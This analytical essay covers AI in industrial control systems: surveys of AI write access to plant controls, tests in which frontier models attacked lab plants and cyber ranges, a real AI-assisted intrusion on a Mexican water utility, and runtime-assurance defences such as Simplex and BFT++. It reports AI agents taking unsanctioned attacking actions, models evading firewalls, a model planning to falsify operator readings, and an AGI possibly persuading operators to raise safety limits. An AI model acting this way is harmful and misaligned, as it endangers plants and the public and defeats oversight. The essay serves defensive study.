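The most direct evidence about practice comes from a SANS Institute survey by instructor Michael Hoffman. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), 37 percent of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the AI systems in operation, 26 percent could change the plant's controls, usually through the cloud. Among respondents with such systems, 26 percent did not know whether theirs could.

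If all of the 37 percent count as operational deployments, about 10 percent of the organisations have AI that can write to their controls. The share would rise to 19 percent if every unsure respondent also has write access. Both numbers could be too high because the 37 percent includes pilots.

The survey deserves some caution. Help Net Security does not give the number of respondents. If there were 300, 26 percent would be about 29 of 111 deployments, and from sampling error alone the true share could be anywhere from about 18 to 34 percent. SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), which announces the results, mentions a single sponsor and lists a marketing director from the security company OPSWAT as one of the two speakers. GovEvents' *OPSWAT* lists the company as a sponsor of the same event. OPSWAT has a commercial interest in alarming results about threats, though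 less obviously in the answers about write access.

The survey also groups all AI together, so it would count both a small model that has adjusted a kiln for years and a language model connected last month. The 26 percent therefore shows that owners are willing to give software from outside the plant a path to their controllers, but not that they have given one to a general-purpose model.

Such a path could still matter later, because a vendor's software update could connect a general model to it. The high share of unsure respondents makes this more plausible. A typical system combines an AI platform, a cloud host and a vendor's control equipment, and Hoffman found that none of these parties documents whether the combination can send commands.

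Other surveys point to similar gaps in knowledge. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that only 11.9 percent of respondents to a vendor-sponsored survey of AI in OT security had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operations. Only 5 percent used AI agents in production for OT security, and 16.2 percent were running a pilot. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) reports that 19 percent of the more than 1,600 leaders surveyed by Palo Alto Networks used AI in four or more operational areas.

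Well-documented deployments with write access are much rarer than one would expect from these percentages. The clearest examples are Google's data-centre cooling and the distillation column at the JSR chemical plant, whose new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted Yokogawa's controller in 2023. Both use narrow AI. In each case, engineers knew exactly what the system could change, which was not true of a quarter of the operational deployments in the SANS survey.

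General-purpose models can also affect a process informally. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* reports that some employees use outside tools such as ChatGPT to try to improve control system performance. If a technician asks a chatbot for better PID gains and types them into the PLC, a general model has changed the control loop, even though it had no write access and no manager approved its use.

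In the same article, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues that plants have little to fear from embedded AI if they follow the ISA/IEC 62443 security standards. Under these standards, owners divide a plant into zones and block any traffic between them that nobody has explicitly allowed. This should stop a device's AI from contacting its vendor without permission. It gives less protection when the owner has allowed the connection because the AI needs it, as with the cloud-based systems in the SANS survey, and none against the technician's use of the chatbot.

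### Whether adoption will stay slow

The best-known argument that caution will last is in *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. A sudden advance in AI research would therefore take years or decades to change the economy. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes would do the most harm.

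Their main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing the tool was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

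A similar error could easily occur at the tank if a model learned to predict overheating from past records and one of its inputs was whether an operator had already turned the heater down. The model would appear very accurate on the historian's data, but in use it would give no warning before the operator noticed the problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor also contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Both improved through repeated practice, but AlphaZero took hours and the cars took more than two decades, because developers couldn't safely let an unreliable car practise everywhere. A general model that had to learn the quirks of a working refinery would face the same restriction.

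The 2026 surveys partly fit this account. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against counting users without asking how much they use the technology, so the 37 percent figure does not by itself show rapid adoption. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Similarly, the SANS survey counts a company that lets AI adjust one pump the same as one that uses it throughout a refinery. The low figure for AI agents in production also suggests that operators are cautious about newer systems.

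The write-access figures fit less well with the idea that safety concerns strongly limit AI in industry. If they did, few deployments would be able to change a process, and their owners would know which ones. But a quarter of the SANS respondents with operational AI did not know whether theirs could, and a company has to know about a risky connection to hold it back.

Adoption could be faster in process plants than in the cases on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, at least for supervisory control of slow processes. The tank's owner can see the effect of a new setpoint within minutes, while a court may wait years to learn whether a prediction about a defendant was right. She also has a PLC and a trip to limit the damage from a bad setpoint, and hospitals and courts usually lack comparable safeguards.

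Their historical example has a similar limit. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. A robot workforce might need changes on that scale, but a model that sends setpoints to an existing PLC does not.

The two authors expect regulation to enforce many of the speed limits, and cite the EU AI Act as an example. Since then, the EU has postponed the relevant duties for critical infrastructure by 16 months. Their prediction covers decades, so the delay doesn't refute it, but it does remove one constraint for about a quarter of the period to the end of 2031.

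*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on an online forum, agrees that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly. Its main objection is that they use such points to play down AI's overall impact.

Slow adoption protects a typical plant better than it protects an industry. If 1,000 operators each had a 1 percent chance of connecting an AGI to their equipment, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99.99 percent. A failure at a power station or water works can affect neighbours and customers who had no part in the decision.

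This distinction changes the earlier estimate of a 0.8 percent chance that AGI is in control by the end of 2031, which used an invented 20 percent chance that someone connects it. If operators treat AGI as they treat today's AI, the SANS figures suggest that the chance of a connection is about 10 percent at a typical organisation, which halves the estimate to 0.4 percent. The chance that at least one plant somewhere in the world connects it is close to 100 percent, which raises the estimate to about 4 percent.

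## What attackers can do with general-purpose AI

The fifth claim is that the people who attack plants will not have AGI either. Taken literally, that is probably true through 2031, since forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply only about an 8 percent chance of AGI by then. But attackers can do a lot with general-purpose models that fall short of AGI. In a laboratory copy of a factory, such models got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In Mexico, an intruder who appeared to know little about operational technology used them to look for a way into a water utility's control systems, though the attempt failed.

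### Why an attacker needs less than an operator

An AI that succeeds 30 percent of the time is useless for running the tank but could be very useful for attacking it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then:

P(at least one success in *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An operator needs every decision to be right. If each of *n* decisions is independently right with probability *p*, the chance that all of them are right is *p*^*n*. The table compares an attack tool that works 30 percent of the time with a setpoint model that is right 99 percent of the time.

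| Attempts or decisions | At least one successful attack, at 30% each | No bad setpoint, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 99% |
| 10 | 97% | 90% |
| 24 | Over 99.9% | 79% |
| 168 | Over 99.9% | 18% |

At one decision an hour, the setpoint model reaches the last row in a week.

The attacker's column is too generous to the attacker because it is based on the assumptions that attempts are independent and failures have no consequences. If a plant doesn't have the weakness a tool looks for, the tenth attempt will fail just as the first did. Attackers can partly avoid this problem by choosing a plant that suits the tool, while the tank's owner has to defend the equipment she has. ITPro's *'An evolution in threat actor capabilities'* describes attackers who used internet scanning services in August 2026 to find poorly protected PLCs.

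Failures can also give the attacker away. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability *d* of alerting staff, who then lock the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is:

P(eventual success) = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and an attacker can keep trying until staff notice a failure, the attacker's overall chance of success is 81 percent when staff notice one failure in ten, 46 percent when they notice half, and 32 percent when they notice nine in ten. Good detection therefore removes nearly all the benefit of trying again.

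However, staff have to respond before the attack is over. *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight*, a report by the US consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, describes a simulation in which an automated attacker took over the corporate network in six minutes. A conventional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to its commander's approval. The firm ran this research for a product it sells, so the comparison may favour human teams less than a neutral one would.

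Attackers also don't need anyone to approve their AI tools, while an owner may need years of records to show that her AI is dependable enough. If an attacker's tool ruins a PLC, the owner pays for the replacement.

### Scarce skills and limited motives

To do serious physical harm, an intruder has to know both how to get into the controllers and how the process will respond. Raising the tank's setpoint to 94 °C takes little engineering knowledge and might spoil a batch. Overheating the tank dangerously is much harder, because the intruder would also have to defeat the separate trip. Few people know both the controllers and the process, which has probably protected plants at least as much as their firewalls have.

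Attacks with physical effects are rare. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that Waterfall Security Solutions, a security vendor, counted 57 worldwide in 2025. Attackers may lack the motive as well as the skill. Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington says in the article that organised criminals want money and have little interest in hurting people, and that states have to fear retaliation.

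AI can increase the number of capable attackers without making anyone more hostile. As an invented example, if 10,000 people want to damage a plant and AI raises the share who know how from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the number of capable attackers grows from 10 to 100. Gartner analyst Katell Thielemann worries that activists, or anyone determined enough, could use AI to learn about control loops from public drawings and manuals. The low count for 2025 is therefore less reassuring if it reflects a lack of skill rather than a lack of motive.

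### Booz Allen's laboratory plant

On 6 October 2026, Booz Allen published a direct test of whether AI can supply the missing skill. The firm has an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant in Chantilly, Virginia. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in layered zones like those of a working factory. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the firm used two advanced models. Staff told the models which parts of the network to work in and gave them general directions, but no source code or engineering documents.

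The models achieved all eight objectives. In one run, they went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, they found the robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it. When a change to the operators' screens had no effect, a model detected that it had altered the wrong version and corrected the mistake.

A single supervisory gateway had open, trusted connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the models had identified. From there, an intruder could send commands to the controllers while showing operators false readings. At the tank, for example, the screen could read 80 °C while the liquid heats up. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, rightly points out that the model only inferred that it could falsify the readings, and that no real operator was fooled.

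The models had to wait for human approval before they exploited a weakness or did anything with a physical effect. An attacker would presumably approve those steps too, so the rule doesn't make the results much less relevant. But it could have made the models look more dependable than they are if staff rejected actions that would have broken something. The models achieved eight objectives, but their success rate was below 100 percent because a local setting blocked a remote motor start in one run.

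Firewalls, network barriers and security software slowed the models or blocked some of their actions, but the models often found a way around them. They relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own communication methods, as a skilled engineer might, but one run combined work that would normally take several specialists days.

Booz Allen calls the results preliminary. It chose the plant and the objectives itself and has not named the models, which makes the results hard for others to reproduce. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it advertises security services for industrial equipment in *OT Cybersecurity for Business*.

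### The UK government's test ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models and does not sell such services. It runs cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI has to complete a whole attack without help. One of them, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

No model had completed Cooling Tower when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By AISI's update of 13 May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had completed it in about 3 of 10 attempts, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, which treats the figure as provisional. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 percent.

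AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a well-run plant in an important way. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* explains that the ranges had no active defenders and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts, so *d* was zero in the formula for eventual success.

In December, AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company's office and research network, not a power plant. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had not deliberately included an attack route for them to find. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429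 for GPT-6 Astra.

This matters to plants because an intruder can reach the control systems through the office network. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main security features, and nobody was watching the network. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's design. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But he says the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

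### Forescout's broken controller

Attacking the software inside a controller is harder than using a default password. Forescout, a company that sells network security, tested such an attack on a real programmable logic controller (PLC). Its researchers already had a working attack on one model of controller and asked Anthropic's Claude to adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer.

The adapted attack worked, but only with a lot of expert help. A researcher steered Claude away from dead ends, pointed it to the relevant flaw and helped it interpret the device's software. The last stage alone took 8 hours and 32 minutes of model time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of research, told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude needed help with what to exploit and how. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have worked faster and more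 cheaply without AI.

Once the hard part was done, Claude produced two working versions of the attack in 12 minutes. When the researchers then tried to extend the attack into a tool for controlling the PLC remotely, Claude wrote to the wrong part of the PLC's memory and permanently disabled the device.

Forescout counts that as a failure. It would be one for an intruder who wanted to control the tank unnoticed, but disabling the PLC might be enough for one who only wanted to stop production. The $500 cost doesn't protect every target either. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* argues that such attacks aren't yet worth the trouble for criminals, but $500 is trivial to a state.

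The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some idea of how quickly attack skills are improving. It tested models on finding previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, called Elite.

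### What intruders have done with AI

The Mexican case is the best-documented real intrusion of this kind. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several government organisations, including a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. The security firm Gambit recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the ones from the utility.

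Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, mostly AI-written attack scripts. Claude did most of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data. Within hours of getting access to the office network, Claude found a server linked to the utility's control systems and recognised its importance, although the attacker had shown no real knowledge of such systems. Claude then studied the vendor's manuals and tried many likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

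Dragos concludes that the AI contributed speed and basic industrial knowledge, but no new way to attack a plant. It also says current fears of AI disrupting infrastructure on its own go beyond anything the company has observed. Dragos sells OT monitoring and uses the case to argue that plants need more of it. Its conclusion about AI is more credible because it works against the company's commercial interest.

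Other attackers have targeted the controllers themselves. In August 2026, US agencies warned of an active campaign against Siemens PLCs in which attackers used AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring software. The agencies said AI had greatly reduced the time and expertise needed to write such tools. TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that the agencies' main advice was to keep PLCs off the internet and update their software, which would also have been sensible before AI.

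News reports of physical damage by attackers have also become more common, though nobody has publicly attributed the damage to AI. Help Net Security reported in October that attackers had disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states over the previous six months, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and had shut a British gas-turbine plant for four days. These attacks show that some groups have the motive to cause physical damage and that people can damage poorly protected plants without AI. A future rise in attacks would therefore not by itself show that AI was responsible.

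AI agents have also attacked systems without anyone asking them to. AISI tested seven models on two ranges, in 122 runs. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, some of which affected real people and organisations, though AISI knew of no real-world harm from them. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models, though only in simulation. No published account describes an agent reaching a physical process in either case. Forescout's ruined PLC comes closest to physical harm, but that agent was doing the task its researchers had given it.

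### Reasons to doubt the worst forecasts

AI models plan attacks more reliably than they complete them. Frenos, another security company, ran 16,980 tests of ten models on simulated water, power and other industrial systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best models produced workable plans about 90 percent of the time. But Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, a Turkish summary of an Axios article, puts their rate of complete success at 17.9 to 31.9 percent. Frenos found that models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have. It also stresses that the study doesn't show AI attacking plants without human direction.

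That is still a worrying success rate for an attacker who can try repeatedly, but Frenos gave the models information about their targets. A real intruder has to collect that information, perhaps on a network where the owner has changed the default passwords and someone reads the alerts. The Monterrey attacker did not get past a password prompt.

Defenders can use the same models. AISI used several to test its own live systems, and they found critical flaws that its engineers had missed. The engineers have since fixed them. The US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces a testbed for checking how language models and agents behave in power systems and other operational technology. Booz Allen sells software that lures attacking AI towards decoys. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* reports the firm's claim that, in its own tests,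 such methods cut successful attacks by more than 95 percent.

These benefits will probably reach office networks sooner than plants. The NCSC wants organisations to install security fixes within hours, which is often impractical in a plant that runs continuously. If AI found a flaw in the tank's PLC on Monday, an attacker could use it on Tuesday, while the owner might have to wait for the next planned stop to install the fix. Until then, she could disconnect the PLC from other networks if production didn't depend on the connection.

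### How much of the threat depends on AGI

Even weak AI models can become dangerous with the right tools. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested 18 models against a corporate network, none of them an AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. Claude Mythos scored 80, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 and ranked 15th. But The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that the order no longer held once the firm paired Sonnet 5 with inexpensive attack software. A planner who watches only for more intelligent models could miss an attacker who has built better tools around an ordinary one.

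AGI could still make the worst attacks more likely because, if it matched skilled process engineers, it would have knowledge of industrial processes that current models may lack. The tests show that current models can do much of the computer work, but they are weaker evidence of whether models understand these processes well enough to cause a disaster. The Booz Allen models had some of that understanding, since they recognised a safety-critical relay and mapped the limits of the robotic arm's movement. But moving an arm is far simpler than overcoming several independent protections at a refinery. It is also simpler than the coordinated attack on many different controllers that Mertoguno and colleagues consider necessary for major damage.

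If attackers don't have AGI, planners have some reason to expect the most elaborate physical attacks to stay rare. But they can't assume that an intruder lacks expert help with passwords, manuals and controller software, because the Monterrey attacker already got that help from commercial models.

Safeguards on those models may stop some attackers, but they help less once similar models are released with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. Haigh expects open models to match GPT-6 Astra's attack skills during 2027, because AISI's reporting suggests that they trail the best models by four to six months. That forecast is uncertain, because AISI cautioned earlier in 2026 that it could not tell from its measurements of the gap whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps in ability. The best open model in Frenos' study also produced workable plans only 36.2 percent of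 the time. If Haigh is right, though, and the tank's owner installs a PLC in 2026 and keeps it for ten years, attackers will have such models for about nine of those years.

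## Safety limits that apply to any controller

If attackers will have expert AI for most of a PLC's working life, the tank's owner needs protections that work no matter who or what sends the commands. Control engineers have built such protections since the 1990s, originally so they could use software too complex to verify. Their main method is runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor overrides a complex controller before the process crosses a safety limit.

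The monitor checks only what a command could do to the process, so the same check works for a PID loop, a language model or an AGI. But it depends on correct limits and accurate sensor readings, and the controller must be unable to alter the monitor. A more capable controller or attacker would be better at exploiting a flaw in any of these. Some other protections would fail sooner because they work only if the controlling AI is narrow and predictable.

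### A simple backup for a complex controller

Simplex, the best-known runtime assurance design, has a complex controller, a simple safety controller and a decision module that chooses between them:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out what state the process would reach if the equipment carried out the command.
3. If the safety controller could still recover the process from that state, the decision module passes the command on.
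4. If not, it rejects the command and the safety controller takes over.
5. Once the complex controller is working properly again, the decision module hands control back.

The decision module can check that a command is safe without determining whether it is a good one. Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) that engineers often can't tell whether a control command is correct, but that it is still safe to run if the resulting state leaves enough room to recover.

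The Boeing 777 uses this principle. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses simpler methods from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the plane within the conditions the secondary one can handle.

Sha gives another example that is closer to the problem of AGI. After major surgery, a patient can press a button to get more morphine from a pump, and too much could be fatal. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, but the pump has to be safe regardless. So engineers already limit what a general intelligence can do through a machine. But the limit covers only the button. A patient could persuade a nurse to change the pump's settings, and an AGI might persuade an operator to raise the tank's limit.

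An early demonstration of Simplex used an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant correction. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi invited audience members to insert any bugs they liked into the control program while it ran. They report in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) that the changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

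The original purpose of Simplex was to make upgrades safe. A new program first runs alongside the old one, and engineers monitor its output but don't use it until it settles. The tank's owner could introduce each new version of a vendor's AI model in the same way.

### Where the monitor must act

Suppose that, with the lags in the thermometer and the heater, detecting trouble and cutting the heat takes 4 seconds in total. To keep the tank below 95 °C, the monitor must act by:

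95 °C − (0.5 °C per second × 4 seconds) = 93 °C

The safety controller can be very simple here, since it only has to switch off the heater. The separate trip at 95 °C stays in place in case the monitor fails.

Runtime assurance can prevent accidents, but it doesn't make a controller good at its task. If a general model chose a setpoint of 94 °C, the monitor would cut the power at 93 °C every time. It would still allow a setpoint that was safe but spoiled the batch.

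A fixed cut-off also rules out some safe behaviour. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, criticise the usual Simplex limits as very conservative. For example, the fixed cut-off prevents the manufacture of a product that needs 94 °C, even though a tank warming by 0.1 °C per second at 93 °C would gain only 0.4 °C in 4 seconds.

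A control-barrier condition avoids this problem by making the allowed heating rate depend on how close the tank is to the limit:

heating rate ≤ *a* × (95 − *T*)

*T* is the tank's temperature, and *a* sets how quickly it may approach the limit. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) describes the general method. Engineers define a quantity that is zero or positive in every safe state and convert it into a limit on the command. For the tank, that quantity is 95 − *T*. The table uses *a* = 0.1 per second and leaves out heat lost to the air.

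| Temperature | Highest heating rate the condition allows | Heater power |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 1.5 °C per second, more than the heater can supply | Up to 100% |
| 90 °C | 0.5 °C per second | Up to 100% |
| 93 °C | 0.2 °C per second | Up to 40% |
| 94 °C | 0.1 °C per second | Up to 20% |
| 95 °C | 0 | Off |

In each 100-millisecond cycle, the tank's temperature can rise by at most 1 percent of the remaining gap to 95 °C, so it approaches that limit without reaching it. Warming from 90 to 94 °C takes about 16 seconds, compared with 8 at full power. A higher value of *a* would allow full heating closer to the limit but leave less room for error.

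These figures apply only if each command takes effect immediately. With the 4-second delay, the owner could replace *T* with *T* + 2, the highest temperature the tank could reach during the delay. The limit on the heating rate then becomes 0.1 × (93 − *T*), which allows full heating up to 88 °C and none at 93 °C. To make the product that needs 94 °C, she would have to shorten the delay, perhaps with a faster thermometer.

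### Rules for an uncertain process

Both calculations treat the tank as predictable, but cold liquid can arrive unexpectedly and the mains voltage can vary. Zhong and colleagues designed the Safe-visor for processes with such random disturbances. Before operation, engineers write the safety rules, set the maximum acceptable probability of breaking them, and build a simplified model of the process.

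At each step of operation, the unverified controller proposes a command, and a supervisor checks it against the rules and the history so far. If the command passes, the equipment carries it out. Otherwise, a safety advisor supplies the command most likely to keep the equipment within the rules.

The rules can cover sequences of events as well as fixed limits. In the paper's main example, one car follows another. The gap between them must shrink to between 0 and 3 within eight steps, stay there for three more, and never leave the range from 0 to 10. At the tank, a similar rule could forbid heating above 85 °C until the liquid has been at its normal level for a minute.

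The guarantee holds however developers trained the AI, but it depends on the simplified model. In the car example, the gap in the model stays within 0.8 of the real gap with at least 99 percent probability at each step. A more detailed model allows a better guarantee but slows the supervisor and can quickly become too large to use. A version with 101 states needed 1.55 megabytes of memory, while one with a million states would have needed about 149,000 gigabytes. Engineers therefore have to leave things out, and a capable controller could cause harm in ways the model doesn't represent.

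The guarantee also covers only a limited period. If the owner accepted a 0.1 percent chance of overheating each hour, and the hours were independent, the chance of overheating at least once in a year could be as high as 99.98 percent.

### Keeping the monitor independent

Early versions of Simplex ran all three parts as software on the same computer, so an intruder who took over the operating system could disable the monitor. In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) moved the safety controller and decision module to a separate chip to protect plants from malware like Stuxnet, which reprogrammed PLCs and hid the changes from operators. Stuxnet drove motors that normally ran between 807 and 1,210 Hz up to 1,410 Hz and down to 2 Hz. A separate device that kept the running motors within their normal range would have blocked both commands.

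S3A also measures how long the control program takes to run. In a test with an inverted pendulum, it detected intrusions that changed the running time by as little as 0.6 microseconds. The timing check works because control programs are usually simple and take almost the same time in every cycle. A language model's response time can vary by seconds, so the check would be useless if one ran the process directly. The Simplex part of S3A would still work, because it checks the physical state.

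Mohan and colleagues assume that only authorised engineers can access the separate chip and that nobody updates the system remotely. The second assumption is doubtful in many plants because vendors update systems online. If the same vendor can update both the AI and its monitor over the internet, one intrusion could defeat both. The tank's owner could avoid this by requiring someone to plug a cable into the monitor before changing it.

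The monitor should also be designed independently of the controller, because a general model that wrote both programs might make the same mistake about the tank in each. The monitor's program is short enough for an engineer to check line by line, so it avoids the testing problem that rules out approving a language model for safety functions.

An independent monitor doesn't help if its readings are false. If the thermometer reports 80 °C when the liquid is at 94 °C, both the fixed cut-off and the barrier condition allow full heating. Al Maruf and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers can't forge or jam the sensor signals, and Sha and colleagues assume that the controllers can observe the state of the plant.

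Adding a second sensor of the same type, such as another thermometer, helps less than it seems to. Mertoguno and colleagues give the example of a drone's motion sensors, which attackers can disrupt with sound. A spare of the same type would probably fail in the same way. Sensors that measure different things are harder to fool, and a drone can check its motion sensors against changes in its position.

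An electricity meter on the heater could provide a similar check at the tank. If the heater has run at full power for 20 seconds, the liquid should be up to 10 °C warmer. If the thermometer shows no change, it is probably wrong, or there is another fault. An attacker who understood the process could forge matching readings, but only with access to both. The meter should therefore have its own wire to the monitor instead of sharing the plant network.

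### Controllers that survive an intrusion

*Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) reviews ways to keep a process safe after an attacker has compromised its controller. Besides Simplex, it covers delayed inputs and regular restarts, both of which rely on physical inertia to keep the process stable during a brief loss of control.

Byzantine Fault Tolerance++ (BFT++) uses delayed inputs. It builds on an older method in which several copies of a controller run together, so that the system keeps working if one fails. Identical copies offer little protection from an attacker, because malicious input that takes over one will take over all of them. BFT++ therefore makes the copies different and keeps one of them slightly behind the others:

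1. Engineers compile the same control program in different ways, so that each copy has a different layout in memory. They can also use different types of processor.
2. Two copies process each input immediately. The same input waits in a short queue before it reaches a third, protected copy.
3. An attacker sends input that exploits a flaw in the program. To take control, it also has to redirect the program to the attacker's code, and the location of that code depends on the layout. The attack may succeed on one copy, but the other should crash.
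4. If a copy fails to produce its output by the end of the cycle, the system treats this as a crash and empties the queue. The malicious input never reaches the protected copy, which takes over.
5. The system restores the other two copies from the protected one.

*A physics-based strategy for cyber resilience of CPS* (Mertoguno, Craven and colleagues, 2019) describes controllers that are deliberately brittle, so that an attack crashes them quickly and ends before it can disturb the process much. Software engineers usually try to prevent crashes, but this design uses the crash as its alarm.

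The method works if:

*Tcrash* ≤ *D* × *Tsc* ≤ *Td* − *Tr*

*Tcrash* is the time from the attack to the crash, *D* is the number of places in the queue, and *Tsc* is the scan cycle. *Td* is the longest time the process can tolerate without control, and *Tr* is the recovery time. The left side ensures that the crash happens before the malicious input leaves the queue. The right side ensures that the process can tolerate both the wait and the recovery.

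If the cycle is 10 milliseconds, the queue has one place and recovery takes 10 milliseconds, a copy must crash within 10 milliseconds, and the process must tolerate at least 20 milliseconds without control. The tank's cycle is 100 milliseconds, so if recovery also took one cycle, the tank would have to tolerate 200 milliseconds without control, in which it could warm by only 0.1 °C.

In practice, the disruption can last longer. Al Maruf and colleagues give a worst case of two cycles under attack and two more to restore the controllers, or 400 milliseconds at the tank. They add that the process needs a period of normal operation before it can withstand another attack. Suppose each attack warms the tank by 0.2 °C and the tank cools by 0.02 °C per second with the heater off. If attacks came less than the 10 seconds apart that the tank needs to recover, the temperature would keep rising until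 the monitor or the trip cut the power.

In MITRE's vacuum gripper test, the backup PLC sat behind a queue of this kind. Mertoguno reports that the gripper kept working through repeated attacks, while the other two PLCs returned to a safe state. This supports the timing argument, at least for a simple process.

Mertoguno and colleagues add filters to stop an attacker from triggering one recovery after another. The filters block any input that has already caused a crash. An AI that could produce many variants of an attack would weaken this defence, because each variant might get past the filters once.

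The most important premise of BFT++ is that the copies differ enough that one malicious input won't work on all of them. Mertoguno and colleagues consider such an input almost impossible, which seems reasonable if the attacker doesn't know the layouts. But an attacker who had stolen all the program files could use AI to write a separate attack for each copy, and might then look for a way to deliver them together. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) points out that BFT++ also assumes the attacker can disrupt only one input signal within a given period.

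Differences beyond layout are harder to obtain. A compiler can give each copy of a program a different layout, but every copy still has the same control method and any mistakes in it. Different operating systems would share fewer flaws, but *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance* (2012) notes that only a limited number exist.

BFT++ also does not stop a valid but harmful command, such as a bad setpoint from an intruder with a stolen password, because all three copies will accept it. Running three copies of a language model that is wrong about the process would not help either, since they would probably make the same mistake.

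### Regular restarts

You Only Live Once (YOLO) needs just one controller, which restarts at fixed intervals whether or not anyone has detected an attack. Each restart clears the memory, loads a clean copy of the program from read-only storage and gives it a new layout. An intruder can therefore keep control only until the next restart.

Restarts can be very frequent if the process has enough inertia. *FIRED* (2017), which uses the same idea, restarted a car's engine controller as often as every 125 milliseconds and a drone's flight controller every second without breaking their safety requirements. The tank could also tolerate short restarts, because losing the command turns off the heater. A drone whose motors lost power for that long would be in more danger.

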